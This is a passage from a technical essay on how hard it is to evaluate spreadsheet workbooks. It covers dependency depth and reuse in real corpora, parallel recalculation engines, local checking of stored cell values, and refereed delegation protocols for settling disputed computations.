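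The unrounded map is still useful as an estimate. Each rounding changes a balance by at most half a cent, and later interest enlarges that difference. At 1% a month, the rounded and unrounded balances differ by at most about $17.50 after 360 months. After 180 months they differ by at most about $2.50 in either direction, so the rounded balance must be one of about 500 amounts. Processors could calculate the second half of the schedule for all 500 at once, then select the right one when the first half is ready. The method is less useful for longer schedules because the number of possible amounts grows exponentially with the number of months.

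### Excel's numbers

Microsoft's *Change formula recalculation, iteration, or precision in Excel* gives a precision of 15 significant digits and a largest positive number just under 10³⁰⁸. A column that starts at 10 and squares the cell above exceeds that limit at the ninth squaring. The remainder proof needs a number of 2G + 1 bits for a circuit of G gates. Fifteen digits hold about 49 bits, so one Excel number can represent a circuit of at most 24 gates. A user could spread a longer number over many cells, but the workbook would then be wider and would reuse results.

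If numbers have a fixed length, every workbook with a fixed number of columns is in NC1. But the tables this requires are impossibly large for 64-bit numbers, so in practice, whether processors can combine rows still depends on the form of the formulas.

Limited precision also makes the result of an addition depend on the order. *On the cost semantics for spreadsheets with sheet-defined functions* (Bock, Bøgholm and colleagues, 2022) models cell values as standard binary floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round the rest. The exact sum of a column containing 1, 10¹⁶, −10¹⁶ and 1 is 2. Adding from top to bottom gives 1, because rounding loses the first 1 when it is added to 10¹⁶. Adding in pairs gives 0, because rounding loses both 1s. Usually, though, regrouping a running total changes only the last digits.

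The number a cell displays may also differ from the number Excel uses in calculations. In Microsoft's example, two cells contain 10.005 and display $10.01, but their sum displays $20.01. The option "Set precision as displayed" makes Excel calculate with the displayed values, which would give $20.02. This has the same effect as applying ROUND in every formatted cell, and it permanently discards the hidden digits.

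### Features that leave the model

Some spreadsheet features make the dependency graph a poor guide to the calculation, or remove it altogether.

**LET** names intermediate results inside a spreadsheet formula. For example, =LET(a,A1+A1,b,a+a,d,b+b,d+d) multiplies A1 by 16. The workbook has a depth of 1 and no reused cell, but the formula contains the chain of doublings that unfolds into an exponentially long expression. Evaluating a one-cell formula of ANDs and ORs is in NC1 without LET but P-complete with it, because the formula can then contain any circuit. Counting each name as a computed cell gives the correct depth and reuse.

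Under Bock and colleagues' rules, IF evaluates its condition and then only the branch that the condition selects. The graph has arrows from the cells in both branches, so it may include more work than a particular set of inputs requires.

**INDIRECT and OFFSET** determine during the calculation which cell to read. If C1 holds 7, =INDIRECT("A"&C1) reads A7, and if C1 changes to 9, the same formula reads A9. A fixed graph therefore can't show exactly which cell the formula will read, but it can safely include an arrow from every cell the formula might read. A circuit can then select the right one of n cells in about log n layers. If no circular reference arises, evaluation stays in P.

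These functions can also make a simple chain harder to evaluate. Suppose each cell in column A holds the number of another row, and C2 contains =INDIRECT("A"&C1), filled down. Column C then follows the row numbers through column A, which is the problem of following a line of arrows listed in arbitrary order. Evaluating column C is L-complete, even though no computed cell is used more than once and the formulas do no arithmetic.

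Cells in a **circular reference** have no valid order of evaluation, but Excel can recalculate them repeatedly. Suppose a loan charges 1% interest on the average of the opening and closing balances, and the closing balance includes that interest. With an opening balance of 1,000 and a payment of 100, each pass computes the new interest as 0.005 × (1,900 + the old interest). Starting from 0, the passes give 9.5, 9.5475 and 9.5477375, and the exact solution is about 9.5477387.

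Microsoft explains that users can limit the number of passes and set the largest change they will accept between them. With a fixed maximum number of passes, a circular workbook is equivalent to one without circular references that has a copy of the cells for each pass, so 100 passes over 1,000 cells become at most 100,000 cells. Without a limit, even a small workbook can run for a very long time. For example, forty cells used as the digits of a binary counter take about a trillion passes to return to their starting values.

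**LAMBDA** lets users define their own functions, and a function with a name can call itself. Suppose a user gives the name STEPS to this function:

`=LAMBDA(n,IF(n=1,0,1+STEPS(IF(MOD(n,2)=0,n/2,3*n+1))))`

The recursive function STEPS halves even numbers, replaces an odd number n with 3n + 1, and counts the steps until it reaches 1. A cell containing =STEPS(27) refers to no other cell, yet it takes 111 steps. Recursion of this kind makes the formula language Turing-complete, so it can express any computation if memory and the number of nested calls are unlimited. No general method can then decide whether a cell will ever finish calculating, and the size of a workbook no longer limits the time it needs. Excel's limits on recursion eventually stop such a calculation, but the dependency graph does not show how much work a single cell requires.

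## How deep and how shared are real workbooks, and how much of them runs in parallel?

For workbooks of 0s and 1s, evaluation can be P-complete only if the workbooks are deep and reuse computed results. Researchers have measured depth in thousands of real workbooks, most of them old, but have measured reuse only indirectly. Most formulas are very close to the inputs, although some dependency paths run through thousands of cells.

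### Path depth in two collections

*Enron versus EUSES* (Jansen, 2015) compares the two collections that most spreadsheet research relies on. The Enron corpus contains more than 15,000 workbooks from 2000 and 2001, which became public with the energy company's emails after its bankruptcy. The EUSES corpus contains about 4,500 workbooks, mostly from the public web.

For each formula, Jansen measured the path depth, the length of the longest chain of references leading back from it. A formula that reads only input cells has a path depth of 1. He also counted each formula's transitive precedents, all the cells it depends on directly or indirectly.

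| Measure per formula | Corpus | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path depth | Enron | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1,205 |
| Path depth | EUSES | 1 | 1 | 2 | 273 |
| Transitive precedents | Enron | 1 | 3 | 18 | 22,702 |
| Transitive precedents | EUSES | 1 | 4 | 15 | 6,536 |

At least half the formulas depend on no other formula, and at least three quarters have a path depth of 2 or less. Precedent counts are higher than path depths because ranges add many cells without adding depth. Lookups raise the counts further. The Enron formula with the most direct precedents has 13,057 because it looks up one value in a table of 256 columns and 51 rows, although it returns the contents of a single cell.

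Jansen left out formulas such as =A1, which only pass on another cell's value. They make up 35% of the formulas in Enron and 22% in EUSES. Most have a path depth of 1, so including them would have made the typical formula look even shallower. They would be worth keeping in a study of reuse, though, because a cell that repeats a subtotal on another sheet is one more use of that subtotal.

These figures describe individual formulas. A workbook's depth is the largest path depth of any formula in it, so a typical workbook can be much deeper than a typical formula. For example, a workbook might have 100 rows that each multiply two inputs, and a running total over the first 40 products. The median path depth of its 140 formulas is 1, but the workbook's depth is 41. Large workbooks also count for more in these figures because they contribute more formulas. The median Enron workbook has 128 formulas,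 and the largest has 175,568, about 1,370 times as many.

OFFSET is the seventh most used function in Enron and INDIRECT the tenth in EUSES, so a graph based on the text of the formulas can miss some real paths. Logical functions such as IF, which can prevent processors from combining rows, account for 3.6% of all uses of operators and functions in Enron and 9.9% in EUSES. These percentages don't measure how many of the IFs are in long chains, where they would make a difference.

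### Paths of up to 200,000 references

In *Efficient and Compact Spreadsheet Formula Graphs* (2023), Tang, Chen and colleagues deliberately chose large workbooks. From about 17,000 Enron files, they kept 593 that had at least 10,000 dependencies and that their software could read, and they added 2,238 large files from GitHub. Across these 2,831 files, the longest path had about 200,000 references, more than 160 times Jansen's maximum, and the cell with the most dependents had about 300,000.

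Choosing large files makes long paths more common in the sample, but it can't explain the difference between the two maxima, because Jansen's sample was supposed to include the large Enron files too. Much of the difference comes from the GitHub files, which use the newer xlsx format and can have about a million rows per sheet. The Enron files use the older xls format, which allows about 66,000 rows, so a chain that runs straight down one column can't have 200,000 cells.

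Even so, the file format is only part of the explanation. Tang and colleagues illustrate their method with an Enron sheet in which every formula in column N, from row 3 to row 6,949, refers to the formula above it. That chain has 6,947 computed cells, nearly six times the maximum that Jansen gives for the same corpus. His software may have failed on the file, or his copy of the corpus may have lacked it. His maxima are therefore best treated as lower limits, but a few missing files would affect the medians and quartiles much less.

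This long chain may still be easy to evaluate in parallel. Each formula in column N is an IF that also refers to columns M and A in its own row and to column A in the row above. This pattern would fit a running total that restarts whenever the typed-in value in column A changes. If so, each row either adds to the total above or discards it, depending only on the inputs, and processors could combine the rows in pairs and finish in 13 rounds.

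The figure of 300,000 dependents measures how far a change can spread, not fan-out, because Tang and colleagues count indirect dependents as well as direct ones. The first cell in a chain of 200,000 has about 200,000 dependents even if only one formula refers to it.

Finding all those dependents can itself be slow. For 20 of the hardest files, they had Excel list the dependents of the cell that had the most. Excel took up to 80 seconds, while their method, which compresses the graph, never took more than 0.44 seconds. They used Excel's programming interface, so Excel may be faster when it marks dirty cells during a normal recalculation.

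### Chains and fixed references

The compression method also shows roughly how formulas refer to other cells. It groups references in neighbouring formulas that follow the same pattern, such as "one cell to the left" or "always H1". A reference to a range counts once, however many cells the range contains. Counted this way, the Enron files have 23.7 million references and the GitHub files have 179.8 million. The shares below are the number of references that each pattern eliminated, divided by these totals.

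| Pattern when a formula is copied down | Example | Enron | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same relative position, apart from chains | A2 in =A2\*B2 | 73.5% | 78.9% |
| Chain through neighbouring formulas | B1 in =B1+A2, entered in B2 | 2.4% | 3.3% |
| One fixed cell or range | $H$1 in =C3\*$H$1 | 16.2% | 13.8% |
| Range that grows with each row | D$2:D3 in =SUM(D$2:D3) | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| Range that shrinks with each row | D2:D$100 in =SUM(D2:D$100) | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

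Most relative references stay within a row. When Tang and colleagues compressed only columns of formulas that refer to their own row, they eliminated 47% of the references in Enron and 69% in GitHub. Such references don't by themselves make a workbook deeper as it gains rows.

The 2% to 3% share of chains is a lower limit on how much of a workbook has to be computed after earlier rows, because the chain pattern only covers formulas that refer to their immediate neighbour in the same block. In a loan schedule, each month's opening balance refers to the previous month's closing balance, which is usually in another column. The method would normally count that as an ordinary relative reference, even though a 360-month schedule has a dependency path of more than 1,000 computed cells.

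The share of fixed references is no better as a measure of reuse, because it mixes input cells with computed ones. Two of the paper's examples are an interest rate and a currency conversion rate, which don't count as reuse if they are typed in. A total at the bottom of a column does count if every row divides by it, as in =B2/B$100. Relative references can also reuse a computed cell, as both references to each balance do in the earlier bank statement. The shares of 16% and 14% are therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on reuse.

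Together, the patterns reduced the number of references to 5.0% of the original in the Enron spreadsheets and 1.9% in the GitHub ones. Large workbooks consist mostly of a few formulas copied many times, which supports treating a workbook as a family that grows row by row.

### Dependency levels in Excel

Excel uses several threads, or separate streams of instructions, to evaluate independent parts of the calculation chain at the same time. Microsoft's *Multithreaded Recalculation in Excel 2007* explains that Excel can't predict how long a cell will take to calculate, so it tries to improve the order with every recalculation.

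*Multi-Thread Spreadsheet Processing with Dependency Levels*, a Microsoft patent application by Duzak, Becker and colleagues (2007), describes one way to divide the chain. In its example, A1 contains =1, A2 contains =A1 and A3 contains =A2. Column B has the same pattern, and C3 contains =A3+B3. The longest path has four computed cells, but the calculation has only two "dependency levels". The first level contains the chains A1 to A3 and B1 to B3, and the second contains C3. Two processors can compute the two chains in parallel, and C3 follows when both have finished.

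The engine finds these levels by trial. Each thread takes formulas from a single list and tries to evaluate them. If a formula needs a value that isn't ready, the thread queues both formulas. When the threads pause, a control thread attaches each dependent formula to the chain of the formula it depends on. If the dependent formula already belongs to another chain, as C3 does, or the formula it depends on already has another dependent in its chain, the control thread moves the dependent formula to the next level instead.

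The number of levels can therefore be far smaller than the depth. A column of 10,000 running totals is a single chain in a single level, which one processor works through. Reuse can add many levels. If the totals are account balances and a second column checks whether each one is negative, every balance has two dependents. Applied literally, the rules then start a new level at each row, so a statement with 1,000 payments would need about 1,000 levels. In either case the engine only decides when to evaluate each cell. It doesn't regroup the additions, which could let processors finish a column of running totals in a few rounds.

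Microsoft says that Excel 2007 evaluates some functions only on its main thread, including INDIRECT, HYPERLINK and functions that users write in VBA, Excel's programming language. HYPERLINK and INDIRECT are the fourth and tenth most used functions in EUSES, so even a shallow workbook may have a lot of work that only one thread can do.

More threads can help even on a computer with one processor. Microsoft gives the example of 1,000 independent cells that each send a request to a server. If the servers can handle 100 at a time, 100 threads can cut the recalculation time to almost a hundredth, because the computer spends most of that time waiting for replies.

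### Puncalc on up to 48 cores

Depth limits how much additional processors can speed up a workbook, but it has little effect when the workbook is large and shallow. Suppose p processors recalculate a workbook of depth d with n computed cells, each of which takes one round to evaluate. All the processors can be busy in at most n/p rounds. In any other round, there are fewer ready cells than processors, so the processors evaluate all of them and shorten every longest remaining path by one cell, which can happen at most d times. The recalculation therefore takes at most n/p + d rounds. With 500,000 cells, a depth of 4 and 24 processors, that is about 20,800 rounds, which is almost 24 times faster than one processor.

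Actual speed-ups are much less regular. Bock and Biermann (2019) built *Puncalc*, a parallel version of the experimental spreadsheet engine Funcalc. Puncalc marks the cells that need new values, puts the starting cells in a queue and creates a task for each cell it takes from the queue. When a task finishes, it adds the cell's dependents to the queue. If a thread needs a cell that another thread is already calculating, it waits briefly. If the value still isn't ready, whichever thread has priority may calculate the cell again, and the engine keeps only one of the results. This repeated calculation lets the threads detect circular references instead of waiting for each other forever.

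Bock and Biermann tested the engine on six large workbooks from a benchmark collection for LibreOffice, a free office suite. Its values matched those of ordinary recalculation on all six. They appear to measure span as the number of references along the longest path, so the number of computed cells on that path may be one higher. The averages per cell are their totals divided by the number of cells.

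| Workbook | Cells | Span | References per cell | Milliseconds per cell on one core | Speed-up on 16 cores | Speed-up on 48 cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ground-water | 126,404 | 1 | 8,697 | 0.64 | 5.47 | 15.59 |
| building-design | 108,332 | 4 | 4,508 | 0.30 | 5.57 | 12.90 |
| stock-history | 226,503 | 3 | 1.4 | 0.29 | 6.51 | 12.53 |
| grossprofit | 135,073 | 3 | 834 | 0.76 | 4.41 | 2.54 |
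| energy-markets | 534,507 | 3 | 538 | 0.31 | 2.17 | 1.53 |
| stocks-price | 812,693 | 3 | 287 | 0.13 | 2.57 | 0.84 |

Four of the six workbooks have a span of 3 or close to it, yet one of them ran more than 12 times faster on 48 cores than on one, and another ran slower. Bock and Biermann were surprised that neither the span nor the number of cells, starting cells or references was a good indicator of the speed-up. The average time per cell doesn't explain it either, since grossprofit has the slowest cells and sped up little. Five of the workbooks fall in the same order when ranked by references per cell as when ranked by speed-up on 48 cores, but stock-history is far out of place, and six workbooks are too few to establish a pattern.

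These workbooks also have spans of only 1 to 4, so they can't show what happens at greater depth. Six artificial workbooks cover a wider range. Each has between 262,146 and 300,002 cells, and every cell performs the same calculation, which takes about 0.7 milliseconds. In "map", one cell feeds 300,000 others and the span is 1, while in "fork" the cells form long chains and the span is 1,001. On 48 cores, map ran 2.24 times faster than on one core and fork 2.42 times faster, so a thousandfold difference in span had almost no effect on the speedup.

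The workbook with the longest span, "prefix", did worst, taking almost twice as long on 48 cores as on one. Those 48 logical cores are 24 physical ones. With 24 processors and a span of 1,100, the limit of n/p + d is 13,600 rounds, compared with 300,000 on one processor, so the span would have allowed a 22-fold speedup.

Most of the lost speed must therefore come from running the calculation. Bock and Biermann suggest that with more than 16 cores, threads compete more often for the same data and repeat more calculations. Their processor also has two chips, and using more than 16 logical cores requires threads to exchange values between them, which is slower than staying on one chip. They could not explain why three of the workbooks kept getting faster anyway.

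Starting the recalculation from many cells probably increased the speedup of the six benchmark workbooks. Their recalculation started from every formula that depends on no other formula, which gave between 10,876 and 35,198 starting cells. The paper acknowledges that this is unrealistic because a user usually edits one cell at a time. Each artificial workbook had one starting cell, and none ran more than 4.5 times faster on any number of cores in the paper's table.

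Treating chains separately did not help. If only one cell referred to a result, the thread that calculated it went straight on to that cell, much as a processor does in Microsoft's scheme. On 48 cores, this reduced the speed-up from 0.56 to 0.35 for "prefix" and from 2.34 to 1.19 for "binary-join", in which pairs of cells feed into one. A thread that follows a chain is more likely to reach a cell whose other inputs aren't ready, and it then has to calculate them itself. Meanwhile, idle threads spend more time looking for work.

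Bock's *Parallel Spreadsheet Evaluation and Dynamic Cycle Detection*, a 2020 manuscript, describes a later, faster version of the engine, in which a fixed set of threads takes cells directly from a shared queue instead of creating a task for each cell. The maximum speed-ups, also with 48 logical cores, were 10 to 20 times on benchmark workbooks and 15 to 32 times on artificial ones. If the artificial workbooks resemble the earlier ones, much of the earlier limit on speed-up came from the engine rather than the workbooks' structure.

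Another approach is to plan the work in advance. *Static partitioning of spreadsheets for parallel execution* (2018) describes an algorithm that estimates how long each cell will take and divides the workbook into groups with similar total times. Its maximum speed-up was 24 times on 48 logical cores. Bock recalls that the planning could take up to an hour, mainly because of the time estimates. Even if it cut a recalculation from 168 seconds to 7, a user would have to recalculate 23 times to make up for an hour of planning.

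Few workbooks need parallel recalculation. The median Enron workbook has 128 formulas, which take less than a tenth of a second on one core at 0.7 milliseconds per cell. At the other extreme, a workbook cited by Bock and Biermann originally took ten hours to recalculate.

### Rewriting blocks of copied formulas

Since large workbooks consist mostly of copied formulas, an engine can also treat a whole block of copies as one operation. *Rewriting High-Level Spreadsheet Structures into Higher-Order Functional Programs* (Biermann, Dou and Sestoft, 2018) cites an earlier finding that 69% of the workbooks with formulas in the Enron and EUSES corpora contain such blocks. The paper separates blocks whose formulas refer to other cells in the same block from those whose formulas don't. The engine can evaluate all the copies in the second kind at once, but in the first kind it has to evaluate each cell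 after the ones it refers to.

Their example of the second kind compares two DNA sequences. Each cell in a grid depends on the cells above it, to its left and diagonally above to the left. The engine divides the grid into quarters. It evaluates the top left quarter first, then the top right and bottom left at the same time, and finally the bottom right, so four quarters take three steps. It can divide each quarter the same way. If it continued down to single cells, a grid of 64 by 64 would take 3⁶ = 729 steps instead of 4,096. Evaluating one diagonal at a time would take 127 steps, the depth of the grid. In practice the engine stops dividing much earlier, once it has a task for every processor.

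A large speed-up does not always come from parallelism. Biermann and colleagues tested two idealised grids of 100 by 100 cells on a laptop with four cores. After rewriting, the independent block ran 2.77 times faster and the block with internal references ran 11.26 times faster, which is more than four cores can account for. They attribute the larger figure mostly to compiled code and faster access to neighbouring cells. On a larger machine, using 32 cores, the speed-ups were 3.14 and 10.3, so the extra cores added almost nothing.

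They also rewrote twelve real workbooks from EUSES, chosen partly for their many large blocks. The average gain was smaller than they had expected from the idealised grids. They attribute this partly to Amdahl's law, by which the sequential part of a calculation limits the overall speed-up. If a fraction f of the work runs on p processors and the rest on one, the speed-up is 1/((1 − f) + f/p).

Their example has 32 cores and 4,500 formulas, 500 of which form an independent block. They give a maximum speed-up of about 1.26. But if every formula takes the same time, f is 500/4,500, or one ninth, and the speed-up is only 1.12. Even unlimited processors would raise it to no more than 1.125. The 500 formulas would have to account for about 21% of the calculation time to reach 1.26.

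This limit comes from the rewriting method, which leaves the other 4,000 formulas sequential even if they are independent. An engine like Puncalc could run many of them in parallel. According to the paper, real workbooks are also often cluttered with small experiments, which may be independent but don't form blocks that the method can recognise.

### Newer collections and workbooks made by AI

Much recent research still uses the old collections. *Back to the Future* (2026) uses Enron and FUSE, a collection of almost 250,000 spreadsheets, to build 2,977 tasks for testing AI systems. According to *The use of Charts, Pivot Tables, and Array Formulas* (2018), the FUSE files came from a public web archive, and several smaller collections from classrooms and audits were apparently never published.

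The size of the old collections is misleading. *Requirements for Automated Assessment of Spreadsheet Maintainability* (2011) counts 4,498 files in EUSES, 4,401 of them found through Google, but only 1,977 contain formulas. Although the compilers had already removed some duplicates, *Kale* (2026) started with 4,233 of the files and had only 1,726 left after removing the remaining duplicates and near-duplicates. Formulas refer to ranges in 39% of those 1,726 files.

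Newer collections contain larger workbooks, but the published statistics mostly describe size. *Finch* (2025) covers finance and accounting tasks with a median of 212 formulas and a mean of 21,500, and treats these numbers as a sign of long dependency chains. Formula counts aren't sufficient evidence of that, because 21,500 formulas that each multiply two inputs would have a depth of 1. *SpreadsheetBench 2* (2026) reports an average of 11.8 worksheets and 593.5 modified cells per task. *FormulaSPIN* (2026) counts functions per formula in a test set from Enron and an Excel forum, where 12.6% of the examples have five or more. *Sheet As Token* (2026) publishes a dependency graph, but it connects whole sheets, and only 104 of its 19,850 connections come from formula references. Most of the rest join sheets that share a key column.

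AI systems that build workbooks can also change the dependency graph without changing the results. *MBABench* (2026) found that ChatGPT Pro and two AI agents that work inside Excel tended to enter calculated values instead of formulas. The values were usually correct, but a workbook built this way has almost no depth or reuse, because the calculation happened outside it.

*MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 AI agents on building financial workbooks from scratch, in about 2,000 runs. The best agent passed 16% of the 101 tasks. The agents often wrote deeply nested formulas, which move depth from the dependency graph into single cells, so counting the cells along a path misses it.

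One of the tasks requires modeling a company's finances for each of 3,653 days, and a mistake on one day carries over to all later days. If each day's cash balance builds on the one before, a correct workbook has a path through at least 3,653 computed cells, three times Jansen's maximum for Enron. The task also contains a circular reference, because the company's value depends on a discount rate that depends on that value.

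### Depth and reuse together

Nobody appears to have measured depth together with the reuse of computed cells. Jansen measured path depth but not fan-out, and Tang and colleagues counted fixed references without separating inputs from computed cells. Their results therefore don't show whether a workbook has one long chain and a separate, widely used exchange rate, or a long chain that reuses a result at every step. The first kind unfolds into a small tree, but the second may unfold into an extremely large one.

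The bank statement and the loan schedule are alike in depth and fan-out, but only the loan schedule grows exponentially when unfolded. To tell them apart, a researcher would also have to count the leaves of each unfolded workbook, which requires only the formulas.

Measuring how depth grows is harder because it requires the same workbook at two or more sizes. Successive versions of a file, each with more rows than the last, would be the most direct evidence, but researchers who clean up a collection tend to remove such files as near-duplicates.

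## Is it easier to check stored values than to compute them?

A saved workbook normally contains the result of every computed cell, so a checker can test those results instead of producing them. Testing takes about as many operations as recalculating, but each cell can be tested without waiting for the others. The depth and reuse that can make evaluation P-complete therefore don't matter as long as all the stored values are present.

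### The consistency requirement

Bock and Biermann describe the goal of recalculation with two maps. The map φ gives each computed cell's formula, and σ gives the cell's value. A workbook is consistent if σ has a value for every computed cell c and evaluating φ(c) with the values in σ produces σ(c). The local check tests this for one cell.

The requirement sets no order of evaluation. *On the Semantics for Spreadsheets with Sheet Defined Functions* (Bock, Bøgholm and colleagues, 2020) adds that an engine may work in sequence or in parallel, and that it doesn't matter whether it "guesses the values or computes them". A checker therefore doesn't need to know how the engine got the stored values.

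The argument used for the five-cell workbook applies to any workbook without circular references. List the computed cells as c₁, c₂, …, cₙ, with each cell after the cells it refers to. The formula in c₁ refers only to inputs, so it produces the correct value, and the local check shows that the stored value is the same. Suppose the first i stored values are correct. The formula in the next cell refers only to inputs and to those i cells, so it also produces the correct value, and the local check again shows that the stored value matches. Repeating this step up to cₙ shows that all the stored values are correct. The checker doesn't need to find the list, because the proof only requires that one exists.

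If any stored values are wrong, the first wrong one in the list fails its local check, because everything it refers to is right. To confirm a single result, a checker needs to run the local check only on that cell and the computed cells it depends on.

No such list exists for a workbook with circular references. Values that pass every check still solve a set of equations, but that set may have many solutions, one or none. If two cells copy each other, any number passes as long as both cells contain it. The earlier loan, which charged interest on its average balance, has exactly one solution, so only the correct values pass the local checks. If A1 contains =A1+1, no number passes. Bock and Biermann's engine gives such a cell the error value #CYCLE!, which spreads to the cells that depend on it and makes the workbook consistent again.

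Random functions need a looser check. Under the rules of Bock and colleagues, =RAND() may evaluate to any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1, so a stored value of 0.42 passes and 1.7 fails. For =7+1/RAND(), the checker must determine whether some random number would give the stored value. A stored 9 passes because 0.5 gives it, but 7.5 fails because RAND() would have to return 2. A cell that refers to a random cell gets an ordinary check, since the random cell's stored value is fixed.

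### The same work in fewer rounds

On one processor, checking stored values locally is no faster than computing them, because the checker evaluates each formula once, follows each reference once and makes one extra comparison per cell.

With many processors, the time that checking saves depends on depth. For n cells of depth d on p processors, the earlier limit of n/p + d rounds falls to n/p, plus a few rounds to combine the results. In a workbook of 500,000 cells with a depth of 4, checking on 24 processors saves at most a few rounds out of about 20,800. It saves far more on a chain of 200,000 cells, which is about as long as the longest path that Tang and colleagues found. At 0.7 milliseconds per cell, recalculating the chain takes 140 seconds on any number of processors, while 24 processors could do the local checks in about six seconds, ignoring overhead.

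When checking stored values, it also doesn't matter how many formulas use a cell, because they can all read the same stored value. A Rule 110 grid with 1,000 rows takes 1,000 rounds to compute row by row, but all its local checks can run in one round.

For workbooks of 0s and 1s with at most two operands per cell, checking all the stored values is in AC0. A constant-depth circuit can look up the stored values that each cell refers to, apply the cell's logical function, compare the result with the cell's stored value, and AND the comparisons together. Evaluating the same workbooks from their inputs is P-complete. If cells can also sum or count over ranges, the check is in TC0. Logarithmic memory is also enough, since the checker can test one cell at a time and reuse the same memory for each.

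A local check still has to evaluate the cell's whole formula, so a deeply nested formula takes longer to check than a short one. A formula with LET can contain an entire circuit, and checking the cell's stored value is then as hard as evaluating that circuit.

### One fault, one failed check

Suppose a faulty program stores 130 in C1 of the five-cell workbook, where the correct value is 125. The program may or may not also update D1 to match.

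| Cell | Correct value | Stored, D1 updated | Local check | Stored, D1 not updated | Local check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 120 | 120 | passes | 120 | passes |
| C1 | 125 | 130 | fails | 130 | fails |
| C2 | 115 | 115 | passes | 115 | passes |
| D1 | 14,375 | 14,950 | passes | 14,375 | fails |

If the program updates D1, both C1 and D1 are wrong, but only C1 fails the check, because D1's new value, 14,950, is 130 times 115. If the program doesn't update D1, D1 is still right but fails, because 14,375 isn't 130 times 115. A cell can therefore fail with a right value or pass with a wrong one. Only the first cell to fail in calculation order is certain to hold a wrong value.

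In a long chain, one fault near the start can make thousands of later values wrong, yet cause only one check to fail. This makes the error easier to trace, but someone who checks only some of the cells may miss it.

### Checking a random sample

If one of a workbook's 758 computed cells fails its local check and an auditor checks 50 cells at random, the chance of finding the failure is 50/758, or 6.6%. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have to check 721 cells. Even if ten cells fail, an auditor who checks 50 at random will find at least one only about half the time.

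These odds don't improve when the fault makes other values wrong. Suppose one fault makes 401 of the 758 values wrong. If the auditor recomputed five random cells from the inputs, they would find a wrong value about 98% of the time. But recomputing a cell from the inputs means evaluating everything it depends on, which is the work that sampling was supposed to avoid.

Sampling works much better when the values are specially encoded. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites the PCP theorem, which covers every problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. The theorem shows how to encode a solution so that reading three random bits is a meaningful test of the solution. Repeating the test makes it as reliable as necessary.

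Such encodings spread every fault across many entries. For example, 758 numbers determine a polynomial of degree at most 757, and two different polynomials of that degree agree at no more than 757 points. Changing even one of the 758 numbers therefore changes at least 999,243 entries in a list of the polynomial's values at a million points. The stored values in a workbook have no such redundancy, so a fault can remain in a single cell.

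### Missing and stale values

Local checks need a current value in every computed cell, but files don't always contain one. According to Microsoft, when a user switches Excel to manual calculation, Excel also turns on the option "Recalculate workbook before saving". If the user turns that option off, perhaps because saving takes too long, stale values can reach the file. Excel takes the calculation mode from the first workbook opened in a session and applies it to all open workbooks, so people can be in manual mode without choosing it. Stale values can also come from another file. If a formula refers to a worksheet that Excel has not completely recalculated, Excel displays a warning but lets the user accept the stored value.

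Suppose someone changes A1 in the five-cell workbook from 100 to 200 and saves the file without recalculating. B1 fails its check because 200 times 1.2 is 240, not 120. C1, C2 and D1 still follow from the old 120, so they pass. All four values are out of date, but the checker reports only one failure, just as if someone had altered B1.

Programs other than Excel often write formulas without calculating them. XlsxWriter's *Working with Formulas* explains that this Python library stores 0 as the result of every formula and marks the file for recalculation when it is next opened. According to XlsxWriter's *Known Issues and Bugs*, the library doesn't calculate results because there are too many possible formulas and dependencies between them. Programs that can't calculate either, such as PDF converters, show the zeros. A programmer can supply a result for a formula, but the library can't check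 whether it is correct.

Other libraries have the same limitation. The manual page *Formulae*, for the JavaScript library SheetJS, describes formula cells with no value. The manual for openxlsx2, a package for the R language, warns users not to trust a stored result until spreadsheet software has evaluated the formula.

Some of XlsxWriter's zeros can pass the check. If all four computed cells in the five-cell workbook contain 0, then B1, C1 and C2 fail, but D1 passes because 0 times 0 is 0.

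A checker who finds missing or stale values needs a full evaluation, where depth and reuse matter again. In Excel, Ctrl+Alt+F9 recalculates every formula in all open workbooks, even if nothing has changed. Another program can also fill in the values, and the checker doesn't have to trust it because local checks would expose its mistakes.

However, a different program may round differently, so the checks have to allow small differences, and these can add up. If each check allows half a cent, the errors can grow to about $17.50 after 360 months, as they did in the rounded loan schedule, without any check failing. When an IF formula compares the balance with a limit, a one-cent difference can change the result completely.

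### Finding the first disputed cell

A checker who can't evaluate every formula, because the workbook is too large or time is too short, can still settle a dispute between two parties who have each done the whole calculation. *Refereed delegation of computation* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2013) shows how a client with little computing power can give the same computation to several servers and find the correct answer if at least one of them is honest.

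Suppose two parties report different final values for a workbook with a million computed cells. They first agree on one order of calculation, such as the calculation chain saved in the file.

The referee then asks each party for a hash of its first 500,000 values. A hash is a short fingerprint of a list, and nobody can feasibly find two lists with the same hash. If the hashes match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the list; otherwise, it is in the first half. By repeatedly halving the list this way, the referee finds the first disputed cell in about 20 questions.

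The parties agree on every value that this cell refers to, so the referee evaluates one formula and learns that at least one party is wrong. The parties must reveal the few values that the formula needs, and the hashes prevent them from changing those values during the dispute.

In the five-cell workbook, suppose one party has 125 in C1 and 14,375 in D1, while the other has 130 and 14,950. In the order B1, C1, C2, D1, they agree on B1 and first disagree on C1, so the referee checks C1 by adding 5 to 120. Checking only D1 would not settle the dispute, because each party's value for D1 follows from its own value for C1.

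Canetti and his co-authors built a working prototype for Windows programs and tested it on cloud servers. *Refereed Learning* (2025) describes protocols of this kind as simpler and significantly more efficient than those for a single untrusted server.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to training neural networks. A referee first finds the training step where two providers' results diverge. Each step is a graph of operations, such as matrix multiplications, which the parties sort into a common order, much like a calculation chain. The referee then finds the first operation whose results differ and recomputes only that one, which takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model.

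Arun and colleagues estimate that having multiple providers run a program and a referee choose between their results takes less than ten times as much computation as running the program once. If every provider is dishonest, the referee accepts a wrong result. Cryptographic proofs need no second provider, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the program itself.

The method also breaks down if two honest parties can get different results. Arun and colleagues prevent this by making all hardware perform additions in the same order, which slows one language model with about a billion parameters by around 60%. *TAO* (2025) instead lets results differ within a tolerance set for each operation. Once the parties have narrowed the dispute to one operation, the protocol checks whether their results differ by more than rounding could cause. If that limit is too loose to be useful,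 a committee votes using thresholds based on measured errors.

### Interactive proofs with one prover

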